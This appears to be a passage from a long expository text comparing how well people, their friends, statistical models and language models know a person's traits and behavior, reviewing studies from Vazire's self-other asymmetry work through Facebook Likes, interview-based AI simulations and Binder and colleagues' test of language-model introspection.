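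Even a small effect of predicting on behavior can matter when self and observer are as close as .51 and .48, so a test needs some protection against it. The simplest is to assign people randomly to two groups, ask one for predictions, and observe how the other behaves, though this design can measure only level accuracy. To calculate correlations, a researcher has to observe the same people who made the predictions, and can add a group that made none to check whether predicting changed the overall rate of the behavior.

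Matching rates would be reassuring but not conclusive. Predicting could make the people who said yes more likely to act and the people who said no less likely, and the two changes could cancel out in the average while still raising the correlation between prediction and behavior. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking about many small choices, so that nobody can remember each prediction and act on it, and by leaving a long gap before observing those choices. With a language model, they can simply observe the behavior in a new conversation that doesn't contain the prediction.

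## Which of their own traits do people know better than others do?

When researchers compare people's ratings of their own traits with ratings by their friends, the more accurate rating is sometimes the person's own and sometimes the friend's. We might expect people to be the better judges of themselves because they have more evidence. Someone who rates herself as anxious or clever is summing up thousands of occasions rather than predicting a single event, and even a close friend has seen only some of those occasions.

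Whether people know their own traits better than others do may depend on the trait. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed the *self-other knowledge asymmetry model*, in which two features of a trait affect who judges it better. *Observability* is how easily other people can see the trait. Anyone can tell that a colleague is talkative, but she can worry all day without showing it, so she should be the better judge of her anxiety. *Evaluativeness* is how strongly people consider the trait good or bad to have. Most people care a lot about being intelligent, which makes it hard to judge their own intelligence neutrally, so their friends should judge it more accurately.

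Both features came from older research on agreement. *Student-teacher agreement on personality traits and social competencies during early adolescence* cites John and Robins's finding that people agree more about traits that are easy to observe and not very evaluative, such as extraversion. But people can agree and all be wrong, so testing the model required an independent criterion.

### An IQ test and an unpleasant speech

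Vazire asked 165 volunteers to rate their own traits. Four friends and up to four strangers also rated each volunteer. WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) describes the tests used to check the ratings. Participants took an IQ test and joined a group discussion with no appointed leader, so that the researchers could see who took charge. They also gave a two-minute speech in a cramped room about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, while stern experimenters filmed them. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire explains that coders later watched the films for signs of anxiety, such as nervous movements of the hands and mouth.

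The essay gives these predictions and results:

| Kind of trait | Traits tested | Expected to be more accurate | More accurate in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Anxiety, self-esteem | Self | Self |
| External | Assertiveness, talkativeness | Friends | No difference |
| Evaluative | Intelligence, creativity | Friends | Friends |

Vazire calls the results consistent with the model, but friends only tied with the self on external traits, which the essay says friends should judge more accurately. The tie doesn't conflict with the narrower summary of the model in the 2010 paper, which predicts only that the self does better on traits that are hard to observe and that others do better on evaluative ones.

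The coders judged anxiety from the outside, much as a friend does, so the criterion should have favored the friends. The participants' own ratings were still more accurate, which strengthens the evidence that people know their own anxiety better than their friends do. The natural explanation is that feelings are private, and people remember being nervous when nobody noticed. Nisbett and Wilson denied that people can observe their own mental processes, but they would have accepted this result because they thought people know what they feel.

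### Wrong in both directions

Vazire found that people's ratings of their own intelligence and attractiveness had almost no relationship to reality, as she describes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science. Self-flattery doesn't fully explain this, because some people underestimated themselves while others overestimated themselves. People close to them often rated them more favorably than they rated themselves, but still gave higher ratings to those who really were smarter or better looking.

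If everyone overrates themselves by the same amount, the correlation between self-ratings and actual ability doesn't change, just as adding five visits to everyone's gym prediction didn't change its correlation with actual visits. Self-ratings become less informative when the errors differ from person to person, especially when less able people overestimate themselves and more able people underestimate themselves.

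*Science Says You Know Your Own Personality Pretty Well* (Ducharme, 2018) describes a study in which people assessed their own personality as well as others did and showed no positive bias. The absence of bias is an average result, so it doesn't rule out large individual errors that cancel out.

### Four days with a recorder

To study how people behave outside the laboratory, Vazire and Mehl, in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008), had 80 students carry a small audio recorder from Friday afternoon to Tuesday night. It recorded for 30 seconds every twelve and a half minutes, and the students couldn't tell when. They could erase anything afterwards but erased almost nothing. Each student supplied about 300 usable recordings, or two and a half hours of sound, and research assistants noted what the student was doing in each one.

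Before the recording began, the students rated how much they did various things compared with the average person. They also named three people who knew them well, including a romantic partner if possible. Most of these people, mainly friends and parents, rated the students online on the same things.

Vazire and Mehl first asked a separate group of 61 people how accurate self-ratings and ratings by others would be. The group expected self-ratings to be more accurate for every behavior except laughing, with an average gap of about one standard deviation.

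There was no overall gap. Across 20 behaviors, self-ratings and ratings by others both correlated .26 with the recordings. The averages conceal some large differences:

| Behavior | Self | People who knew them well |
|---|---|---|
| Watching TV | .55 | .39 |
| Listening to music | .40 | .34 |
| Talking on the phone | .37 | .40 |
| Arguing | .28 | −.05 |
| Being with other people | .14 | .36 |
| Attending class | .07 | .33 |
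| Talking one-on-one | −.06 | .25 |

Only three of the 20 differences were statistically significant. Self-ratings were more accurate for arguing, and others' ratings were more accurate for attending class and talking one-on-one. About one significant difference would be expected by chance, so any single row needs caution. The result for arguing is the most doubtful, because arguing occurred in only 0.2% of recordings, which is less than one recording per student.

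The finding that self-ratings and ratings by others complement each other is better supported. Adding the ratings by others to the self-ratings significantly improved the prediction for seven of the 20 behaviors, and adding the self-ratings to the ratings by others did so for seven. On average, each source explained an extra 4% of the variance in behavior. The people who knew the students therefore weren't just repeating what the students believed about themselves. They did this well even though many of them were parents or friends from home, who seldom saw the student in the place where the behavior occurred.

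Using several observers gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with insight, because individual errors partly cancel when researchers average the ratings. Suppose each of *k* observers has a correlation of *r*₁ with the criterion, and the observers' ratings correlate with each other at *a*. Their average rating then has a correlation of

*r*ₖ = *r*₁ × √[*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*)]

In the recorder study, agreement between observers, *a*, was .32. At that level, averaging the ratings of four observers who each reached .20 would give a correlation of .29, even though no individual observer was more accurate. Vazire and Mehl checked for this effect by using one friend per student. The average correlation was .23, so most of the observers' accuracy didn't depend on averaging. Averaging could also have increased the friends' lead on intelligence in the 2010 study, which had four friends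 for each participant.

The students had an advantage too, because they rated themselves just before the recording started. Someone who has said that she sings a lot may sing more that weekend and so make her rating come true, like the students who predicted that they would volunteer for charity and were then asked to.

### The criterion can pick the winner

Vazire and Mehl turned to recorders because earlier studies seemed to contradict each other, and the results lined up with the choice of criterion. When researchers observed behavior in a laboratory, other people's ratings did better:

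| Laboratory criterion | Self | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Coded behavior (Kolar and colleagues) | .28 | .44 |
| Psychologists' ratings of performance in a group task (John and Robins) | .58 | .84 |
| Outgoing behavior (Levesque and Kenny) | .39 | .65 |

In the last of these studies the observers had only just met the person.

Shrauger and colleagues asked people and those close to them to predict events in the participants' lives, such as forgetting an appointment or telling a joke that falls flat. Six months later the participants reported what had happened, and their own predictions matched these reports better than those of the people close to them. But the participants' views of themselves may have influenced both their predictions and their reports. A woman who thinks of herself as forgetful, for example, may both predict and remember more missed appointments, so her two answers would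 agree even if both were wrong.

The problem of checking self-ratings against other self-reports is worst for anxiety and other moods. Spain and colleagues found that self-ratings of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel bad, predicted people's momentary reports of negative feelings better than ratings by others did, but those reports also came from the people themselves. A purely behavioral criterion avoids this overlap but may miss part of the trait, since some people are anxious without showing it. Vazire and Mehl concede that for experiences people can report deliberately, a criterion that doesn't rely on self-report is impossible by definition. Researchers who ask language models to rate their own traits face a similar choice between self-report and behavioral criteria.

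The recordings don't fully avoid this problem either, since a critic could say that a research assistant listening to them is another observer, so the criterion favours the friends. Vazire and Mehl reply that the assistants and the friends do different things. The assistants noted whether a student was laughing or on the phone in one short clip, whereas a friend forms an impression over years of acquaintance, much as people form impressions of themselves. This reply is convincing for behaviour like watching television, but it would be less convincing for a trait like kindness, where the assistant has to interpret what he hears.

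Some studies compare ratings with medical outcomes, which don't depend on anyone's opinion. In one that Vazire and Mehl describe, spouses rated how well heart-failure patients could cope with their condition. These ratings predicted who would survive the next four years, even after accounting for the patients' own ratings. In another, the severity of calcium deposits in patients' coronary arteries was related to how hostile their spouses rated them, but not to how hostile they rated themselves. Hostility is both visible and undesirable, so the model correctly predicts that spouses judge it better. But survival and artery disease have many causes besides personality, so they are very indirect measures of it.

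### Grades, jobs and close acquaintances

Luan and colleagues (2019) point out that the 2010 study did not directly test conscientiousness and agreeableness. Both traits are fairly visible and fairly evaluative, so observers should judge them well. The best evidence comes from *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010), which combined results from 263 samples totaling 44,178 people. Most of the ratings concerned the five broad traits that psychologists commonly use: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism).

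Connelly and Ones found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, and improved predictions when added to self-ratings. They adjusted the figures to what a single observer would achieve, so averaging several observers' ratings doesn't explain the difference. They also excluded cases in which the same supervisor had rated both an employee's personality and work.

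The comparison was indirect, however. Many of the studies had no self-ratings, so Connelly and Ones took those from earlier meta-analyses of different people. They note that the earlier work on job performance used a statistical correction that theirs did not, which may have made self-ratings look somewhat better by comparison, so the observers' lead may be understated. On the other hand, a student who knows that a classmate gets top marks may rate the classmate as hard-working for that reason. The rating would then predict grades partly because it was based on them.

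There were also few studies of this kind to combine, and grades and job performance are not measures of personality. A conscientious student can fail a course for many reasons. Observers' ratings predicted success at school and work better than self-ratings did, which is good evidence that they contain something true that self-ratings miss, but it doesn't show that observers know more about a person's conscientiousness in general.

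### Later tests of the model

*Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* (Beer and Vazire, 2017) tested this more directly by recording 87 people over two days and looking for behavior that reflects each of the five broad traits. Self-ratings and acquaintances' ratings both had some validity for most traits, though the effects were modest. Strangers' ratings had some validity for extraversion, the easiest of the five to see.

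A larger study covered abilities, where tests provide a firmer criterion. Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues (2018), in *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, tested 448 Austrian pupils on six abilities. The pupils estimated their own, and two randomly chosen classmates estimated them too. These are the correlations with the test results:

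| Ability | Self, age 14 | Classmates, age 14 | Self, age 18 | Classmates, age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | .08 | .26 | .19 | .28 |
| Numerical | .43 | .46 | .53 | .36 |
| Spatial | .10 | .14 | .31 | .16 |
| Creativity | .34 | .22 | .32 | .28 |
| Managing one's own emotions | .37 | .02 | .39 | .13 |
| Managing other people's emotions | .46 | −.01 | .48 | .19 |

Most of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected pupils to judge their own creativity less accurately than their classmates did, as in the 2010 study, but the pupils did at least as well. They also expected classmates to judge accurately how someone handles other people's feelings, since this should be visible at school, but the younger classmates could not.

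The results look bad for the evaluativeness half of the model in particular. All six abilities are good to have, so observers should have been ahead on all of them. They were clearly ahead only on verbal ability at 14. Neubauer and colleagues followed Vazire in treating a gap between two correlations as substantial if it exceeds .15, and by this rule the self was ahead on both emotional abilities at both ages, and on numerical ability at 18. (In a study the size of Vazire's, with 165 people, even a gap of .15 could be a fluke. If self-ratings and friends' ratings correlate at about .3, the gap has to reach roughly .18 to be statistically significant.)

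The design favored the pupils' self-ratings, though. They rated each of their own abilities immediately after taking the test for it, when they could easily remember how hard they had found it. They rated their classmates only at the end of a session of nearly three hours. Someone who has just got stuck on a series of number puzzles can report that she is bad at numbers without knowing much about her ability in general.

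The emotional tests have another weakness as a criterion. They described an emotional situation and asked pupils to choose one of four responses. If a pupil chose what she would do herself, the test was partly a self-report. Her self-rating could then match it for the same reason that people's predictions matched their own recollections in the study of missed appointments. This could account for some of the largest self-advantages in the table.

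*Believing in one's abilities*, a 2022 review covering further studies by the same researchers, reports that the overall pattern held up. Others often knew more about a person's verbal intelligence, people mostly knew more about their own emotional abilities, and both had some insight into numerical intelligence and creativity. The friends' advantage in judging creativity in 2010 therefore doesn't seem to generalize, and their advantage in judging intelligence may hold for verbal but not numerical ability.

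People's behavior also varies within a day, and someone can know that she is generally kind without noticing when she is being unkind. In *Do People Know What They’re Like in the Moment?* (2019), Jessie Sun and Simine Vazire had 248 people wear a recorder for a week and report four times a day how they were behaving. Observers then rated the recordings. According to Live Science's *People Don't Know When They're Being Jerks*, people were fairly accurate about when they were being outgoing or shy, and reliable or haphazard, but less accurate about when they were being rude.

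The model predicts poor self-knowledge of rudeness because rudeness is visible and undesirable. But reliability is desirable, and people knew when they were being reliable. The model treats the two traits alike, so it doesn't explain why self-knowledge differed. One possible reason is that rudeness depends on how a remark comes across. A man who meant to tease a friend may honestly report that he was being friendly, while an observer who hears only the recording thinks he was rude. By design, the criterion counts the observer's judgment as correct. No friends rated the same moments, so the study can't show whether they would have done better.

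### Missing information or distorting motives?

*Others Sometimes Know Us Better Than We Know Ourselves* and a 2020 handbook chapter, *Self–Other Knowledge Asymmetry (SOKA) Model*, give the same two explanations for people's blind spots. Sometimes people lack information that others have. A man who interrupts his colleagues doesn't see their faces fall, because he is thinking about what to say next. In other cases he has the information but misreads it, because he doesn't want to be someone who interrupts.

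One way to tell these apart is to show people how they look to others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who knows you best?* reports that watching themselves on video hardly changes people's opinions of themselves, while others watching the same video easily point out traits that the person had missed. Vazire writes in her National Humanities Center essay that when her group gave people small doses of feedback, it also had little effect on how they saw themselves.

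This suggests that missing information isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that a motive is distorting people's views of themselves. A stranger judges from the video alone, while the person in it has decades of other evidence and might reasonably give one video little weight. Giving people more feedback would be a better test.

Being good with words and being good with numbers are both desirable, so a wish to look clever should distort self-ratings of both. In the Austrian study, pupils' estimates of their numerical ability were among their most accurate, and their estimates of their verbal ability were among the worst. Neubauer and colleagues suggest that pupils know where they stand in mathematics because they get so much feedback on it. If so, years of clear feedback can overcome such motives. The verbal estimates may also have been poor because the questions were partly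 about speaking well, which the test didn't cover. But classmates answered the same questions and were somewhat more accurate.

The other half of the model is that observers lack information about internal traits. If so, observers who get to know someone well should improve most on the traits that are hardest to see. Connelly and Ones conclude that they do, because intimacy improved ratings of traits such as emotional stability but made little difference for evaluative traits such as agreeableness. Spending a lot of time together wasn't enough, since colleagues' ratings agreed with self-ratings only slightly more than strangers' did.

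Connelly and Ones compared roommates with housemates, who merely lived in the same house or dormitory, and found the opposite of the general conclusion. Closer contact barely helped with emotional stability, for which roommates' ratings correlated .41 with self-ratings and housemates' ratings .37. It helped more with agreeableness, for which the correlations were .43 and .21. However, only three samples of housemates rated emotional stability.

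Agreement with self-ratings is also an awkward measure here because it treats the self-rating as the truth. If someone has a distorted view of her own kindness, a friend who sees her accurately will disagree with her however well he knows her. When agreement does improve, it may be because she told the friend about her worries. He would then be repeating her self-report, as the observers in the study of deadlines may have done when they read the targets' own predictions.

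Motives can distort an observer's ratings even when the observer has plenty of information, as parents do. Vazire told the Association for Psychological Science that her group had mostly stopped collecting parents' ratings because they were useless: parents described every child as brilliant, beautiful and charming. If parents give all children top marks, their ratings can't distinguish one child from another, and correlational accuracy disappears. Friends exaggerate too, but they exaggerate more about people who have more to boast about, so their ratings can still distinguish between people.

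People err in both directions when judging their own intelligence, and this is the hardest evidence to interpret. A wish to think well of oneself can explain why some people overestimate their intelligence but not why others underestimate it. Vazire and Mehl list other motives, including a desire to confirm one's existing opinion of oneself, which may be low. That is plausible, but people who didn't know how intelligent they were would also err in both directions. Unless researchers can predict who will err in which direction, the pattern doesn't favor motives over ignorance.

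An experiment could separate two causes of inaccurate self-ratings of intelligence, a lack of information and the wish to be clever. Researchers could pay some people for accurate self-ratings, which gives them a reason to be honest with themselves but no new information. They could show others their results on a series of similar tests, which adds information but doesn't remove the wish to be clever. If payment alone made self-ratings as accurate as friends' ratings, the people who were paid must already have had the information.

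## How well can a statistical model know a person?

Researchers can fit a statistical model to a long record of a person's behavior and use its predictions about the person instead of those of friends or classmates. This is the closest precedent in human research for a trained observer.

By the 1960s psychologists were doing this with experts, using a method called *judgment analysis*. An expert judges a long series of cases, each described by the same numerical variables, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. A linear regression then finds the weights on those variables that best reproduce her judgments. The fitted model is the observer here, whereas in the studies of homes and films it was the criterion.

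### A formula that beat the clinicians

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reports that for many clinical judgments a simple formula of this kind predicts an expert's ratings about as well as the expert's own repeated ratings would. He then tested whether the formula could also judge patients in the expert's place. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used personality test results to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

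The clinicians' ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses on average, and the formulas' ratings correlated .31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they modeled. Even when Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

A formula that learned only from a clinician can be more accurate because it is consistent. People get tired or distracted and rate the same case differently on different days. Goldberg used an equation that shows what this costs:

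clinician's accuracy = *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

*R*ₛ is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the formula's predictions of them. *R*ₑ is the correlation between the diagnoses and the predictions of the best formula for them. *G* is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and *C* is the correlation between what they leave unexplained. The first term is the accuracy a clinician gets by following her formula, and the second is whatever accuracy she gets by departing from it, perhaps because she notices an unusual combination of scores.

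The formula is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is just *G* × *R*ₑ. These averaged .68 and .46, which gives .31. The clinicians were less consistent. Their *R*ₛ averaged .77, which lowers the first term to .24, a loss of about .07. Their departures from the formula showed little insight (*C* was only .08) and added back about .05.

Averaging all 29 clinicians' ratings also cancels much of the random error. The averaged ratings correlated .35 with the diagnoses, and a formula fitted to those averages correlated .33, so the formula no longer had an advantage.

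The contest was about diagnosing patients, and nobody asked the clinicians to predict their own ratings, so the results don't show that the formulas were a better source of knowledge about the clinicians than the clinicians themselves. The .77 is a better measure of how well a formula modeled its clinician, but it measures only prediction. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) write that hundreds of studies have produced useful models of people's judgments, even where the models don't match the mental operations behind them.

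### Stating a policy and recognizing it

The weights experts say they use often match the fitted weights poorly. Newell and Shanks cite a study of 13 professional stockbrokers in which stated and fitted weights correlated at only .34. People tend to overstate how much they rely on minor factors and understate how much they rely on major ones.

Reilly and Doherty used each set of weights to predict judgments left out of the fitting. In almost every case, the fitted weights, which serve as the trained observer, predicted the target's behavior better than the self-reported weights did.

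But Reilly and Doherty also turned each student's stated and fitted weights into profiles, mixed them with other people's profiles, and asked the student to find their own. The students did far better at this than their stated weights would suggest. Some said they had remembered the numbers they gave earlier, but that explains only how they recognized their stated profiles, since they had never seen the fitted ones.

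Harries and colleagues repeated the test with British family doctors in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). As Newell and Shanks describe it, the doctors had decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as those that lower cholesterol, for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of them their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With charts of stated weights, the figure was 50%.

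People can recognize their own decision policy without being able to state its weights accurately. A doctor may know that she takes cholesterol very seriously and mostly ignores age, but have no idea whether cholesterol accounts for 30% or 50% of her decisions. A chart with a tall bar for cholesterol and a short one for age will still look right to her. People can therefore state inaccurate weights either because they don't know their policy or because they have trouble expressing it in numbers.

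Recognition is also a lower standard, because one unusual preference might be enough to pick out a chart. If everyone who didn't recognize their own chart guessed, a hit rate of 48% means that only about three doctors in ten recognized it. No colleagues tried to pick out the doctors' charts, and someone who had worked next to a doctor for years might have done as well. The result is therefore evidence of some self-knowledge, but not of privileged access.

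In a second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding. Their choices roughly corresponded to how much influence they said each item had, but not to how much weight it had in their decisions. They may have known what they attended to rather than what they used. A doctor who always checks a patient's age, but seldom lets it change the prescription, could honestly report that age matters to her. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between content and process.

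The fitted weights can be wrong too. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes this research as comparing a statistician's attempt to recover a policy with the judge's own attempt. Harries and colleagues give an example in which the statistician's attempt would mislead. A doctor assessing high blood pressure might use either a patient's weight or a blood pressure reading, because the two go together in real patients. Experimenters usually make such factors independent to separate their effects. If the doctor keeps switching between them in such an experiment, the regression will show only moderate reliance on each, and her report that both are very important will look exaggerated. Cash and Oppenheimer add that a simple regression can't represent a preference for a house that is neither too small nor too large.

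Better questions may narrow the gap between declared policies and fitted weights. Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to draw out the policies of 19 flight instructors, and for 12 of them the declared policy predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did. Twelve out of 19 could easily be chance, but it is much better than predicting worse than the weights almost every time.

### Personality from Facebook Likes

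A regression fitted to one expert learns from that expert's own judgments, but a model can also learn from many people how behavior relates to personality and apply this to someone new. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell did so in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), using 86,220 Facebook users who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire. They fitted models to predict the questionnaire scores from the pages each user had "liked", and tested the models on users left out of the fitting.

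The models' estimates correlated .56 with people's self-ratings, compared with .49 for ratings by a Facebook friend. According to the University of Cambridge, a model needed 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a parent or sibling, and 300 for a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes. The accuracy figures for these four groups came from the meta-analysis by Connelly and Ones, so their members had rated other people in other studies.

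The comparison also favored the models because they had learned from thousands of self-ratings how people with certain Likes describe themselves, and they were scored on how well they matched such descriptions. The friends were trying to say what the person was like. If people who like a certain page tend to overrate their own conscientiousness, a model will learn to overrate it too and score higher for it, while a friend who rates it correctly will score lower.

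Youyou and colleagues therefore also tested the estimates against outside outcomes, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The models' personality scores predicted these better than the friends' ratings did. For some outcomes, they also did better than the self-ratings the models were trained on.

This is possible for the same reason that Goldberg's formulas could beat the clinicians they modeled: a model fitted to many people's self-ratings drops some of the error in each one. For example, people rate themselves by comparison with those around them, so a quiet woman with even quieter friends may call herself outgoing. *Couples, Friends Show Similarity in Personality Traits After All*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study suggesting that models can avoid this error. Estimates from Likes and status updates showed that friends and partners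 have similar personalities, which questionnaires had missed. But friends may also like the same pages for reasons unrelated to personality, which would make their estimates similar too.

When the models predict outside outcomes better than self-ratings do, they are outperforming people's ratings of their own broad traits, not their answers to a question about the outcome. Someone who takes drugs knows it and could have said so. Likes can also reveal an outcome fairly directly, as when someone likes a political party's page, and traces of this may survive in the personality scores. The result shows that a model's trait scores can be more useful than self-ratings for some predictions, but not that those scores contain anything people couldn't have reported about themselves.

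Language models can estimate personality from text without any such fitting. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users and asked them to rate each user on the five broad personality traits. The models' ratings correlated .29 with self-ratings on average, against .30 for friends' ratings in a subset of 68 users. Both models are now several generations old.

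### Simulating a thousand people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used an AI voice interviewer to talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, with follow-up questions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, a personality inventory, and several economic games played for money. Two weeks later they completed these again.

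The researchers gave a language model each interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would. In the original version of the study, these simulations scored 85% on the survey. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers predicted correctly.

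The researchers have since revised the study using Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. They also tried adding each person's other survey answers to the interview, and finetuning a smaller model on other participants' data, including those participants' answers to the questions the model had to predict. The table shows raw accuracy and accuracy as a share of people's own consistency. It also shows how much of the gap between always giving the most common answer and matching that consistency was closed.

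| Method | Answers predicted correctly | Share of own consistency | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Finetuned model, interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

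Dividing by people's own consistency makes every method look good. Even giving everyone the same answers scores 75% on this measure. The last column better shows how much a model knows about a particular person, and by that measure the best simulations now cover between two thirds and four fifths of the distance. A much simpler statistical model, built from decision trees, got 72.6% of answers right using demographics and the other survey answers, so the frontier language model was barely more accurate. However, the decision trees, unlike the language model, had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions.

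Park and colleagues also checked whether the simulations resembled the individual or just a typical American. Peng and colleagues had reported that simulated people, often called digital twins, were too generic. Park and colleagues found the same problem when they supplied only demographics. Those simulations agreed 61% of the time with the person and 75% with a simulation given no information about the person. With the interview and survey, agreement was 73% with the person and 64% with the uninformed simulation.

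Other recent work is less encouraging. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), language models filled in personality questionnaires on behalf of people whose writing they had read. Many of the models had a low average error only because they stayed close to the population average, where most people are. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits. These results may differ from the survey results because the studies used different tasks and models.

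The simulations also owed much of their success to what people had told the interviewer. The transcripts directly answered about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For instance, a person who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The observer used the targets' self-reports and hadn't watched their behavior. The students who read others' plans for a tutorial and predicted when they would finish it also used self-reports.

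### Why people's own consistency limits the observer

No observer can predict random variation. If a woman would answer yes to a survey question on some days and no on others, even someone who knew her perfectly would sometimes predict her answer wrong. People's consistency therefore limits how accurate any observer can be, and a score of 75% means much more when people repeat 80% of their answers than when they repeat all of them.

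However, the rate at which people repeat themselves isn't exactly the limit. Suppose someone has a usual answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it 90% of the time. Her answers on two occasions match when both are usual or both are unusual:

.9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82

If a person gives her usual answer 90% of the time, an observer who always predicts that answer will be right equally often. He will predict her answers better than her own earlier answers do, because those contain random errors that his predictions lack.

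The size of this gap depends on how the inconsistency is spread. If she is completely firm on some questions and in effect tosses a coin on the rest, the gap disappears, because she has no usual answer to the questions that vary. For yes-or-no questions, a repeat rate of 79.5% is compatible with a true limit anywhere from 79.5% to about 88%. Over two weeks, people may also change their minds, which lowers the repeat rate, or remember their earlier answers, which raises it. An observer could therefore score slightly above 79.5% on the survey.

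### When the criterion is what people say

Even an observer that beat the repeat rate would have shown only that it knew what people usually say, not that it knew them better than they know themselves. As with friends' ratings, scoring an observer against self-ratings gives it credit for matching people's view of themselves but not for correcting it.

In the Facebook study by Peters and Matz, the language models' ratings of conscientiousness agreed more with friends' ratings than either did with the users' own. Perhaps the friends and the models had noticed something that the users had not, or perhaps they shared a stereotype about what careful people post. Both the friends and the models look inaccurate when scored against self-ratings. *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* quotes the psychologist David Funder, who recommends gathering as many criteria as possible,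 including agreement among observers and predictions of behavior.

The economic games gave Park and colleagues a criterion of this kind, because participants decided what to do with real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the interview and survey were off by .29 on average, compared with .27 for predictions from demographics alone and .28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by only .21. Their choices were therefore partly stable, but two hours of self-description didn't help the model predict them.

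Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect behavior when money is at stake. That would fit the students who overestimated how generous they would be. But the simulations erred in a different direction, choosing the most profitable option more often than the participants did. The fault may therefore lie at least as much in how the language model predicts people will play as in what people said about themselves. Asking participants to predict their own choices before playing would have helped to separate these explanations. Accurate predictions would have shown that the participants had the information and that the interview or the model lost it.

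## How is one language model tested against another trained to predict it?

Nobody asked the participants in the economic games to predict their own choices, so their self-knowledge couldn't be compared with the simulations. With language models, researchers can easily collect both self-predictions and an observer's predictions. In 2024 Binder and colleagues finetuned one model to predict its own answers and a second model to predict the first one's answers, then compared their accuracy. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this the standard test for privileged access, though later results with it have been mixed.

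Binder and colleagues credit Kadavath and colleagues (2022) with a similar earlier experiment, which gave some evidence that a model judges what it knows better than a second model finetuned on the same data does.

The 2024 test used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B (Llama 70B from here on), all several generations behind the best models of late 2026. Their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but researchers still use the test's design.

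### A definition with an observer built in

Binder and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same question and the first model's training data, does not. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) also required people to report more accurately than an observer, but their observer had only a general description of the situation.

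The definition excludes facts that anyone could work out. A model may correctly report that the second digit of its answer to 9 × 4 would be 6, but almost any other model would report the same.

A commenter on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, the researchers' post about the work, objected that a model is a product of its training data, so every fact about it follows from the data in principle. The researchers replied that training also depends on chance, such as the random numbers a model starts from. They meant to exclude facts that an observer could reach by ordinary reasoning, for instance by asking what a reasonable person would do. They also concede in the paper that a better observer might succeed where one fails.

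### From prompt to score

The researchers first collected the target model's answers to short prompts. The target had to complete a sentence from Wikipedia, continue a list of countries, or choose between two courses of action. They then recorded a property of each answer, such as its second letter, whether a number was even, or whether the model had picked the option that made more money. The finetuning data consisted of about 30,000 questions about such properties, with the correct answers.

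Given a prompt for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, the target model answers "Togo". The finetuning question quotes this prompt and asks what the second character of the model's response would be, and the correct answer is "o". The observer trains on the same question and answer, even if it would have named a different country itself.

The test uses six datasets that neither model saw in training, including one with animals instead of countries. Suppose the prompt is "sheep, lion, cow" and the target, in a fresh conversation, continues with "horse". The criterion is again "o", the second letter. The target and the observer each predict this letter in separate conversations. The target scores a point if it answers "o", while an observer that answers "i", based on "pig", doesn't. An observer that answers "o" based on "goat" would also score, by luck. Each model's accuracy is the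 percentage of prompts for which it predicts the correct letter, and the self-advantage is the difference between the two accuracies.

The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model that was asked for its whole answer could ignore the word "suppose" and just respond to the prompt. They also didn't let the models write out any reasoning, since the target could then write "horse" and read off the second letter. Instead, it has to choose the animal and find the letter in a single pass through its network, before it produces any text.

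Using fresh conversations also keeps a prediction from influencing the behavior, which is harder to do with people. In an experiment that Binder and colleagues mention, Bostyn and colleagues asked people how they would act in a moral dilemma, then confronted them with a real version one to two weeks later. By then, the participants may well have remembered their answers.

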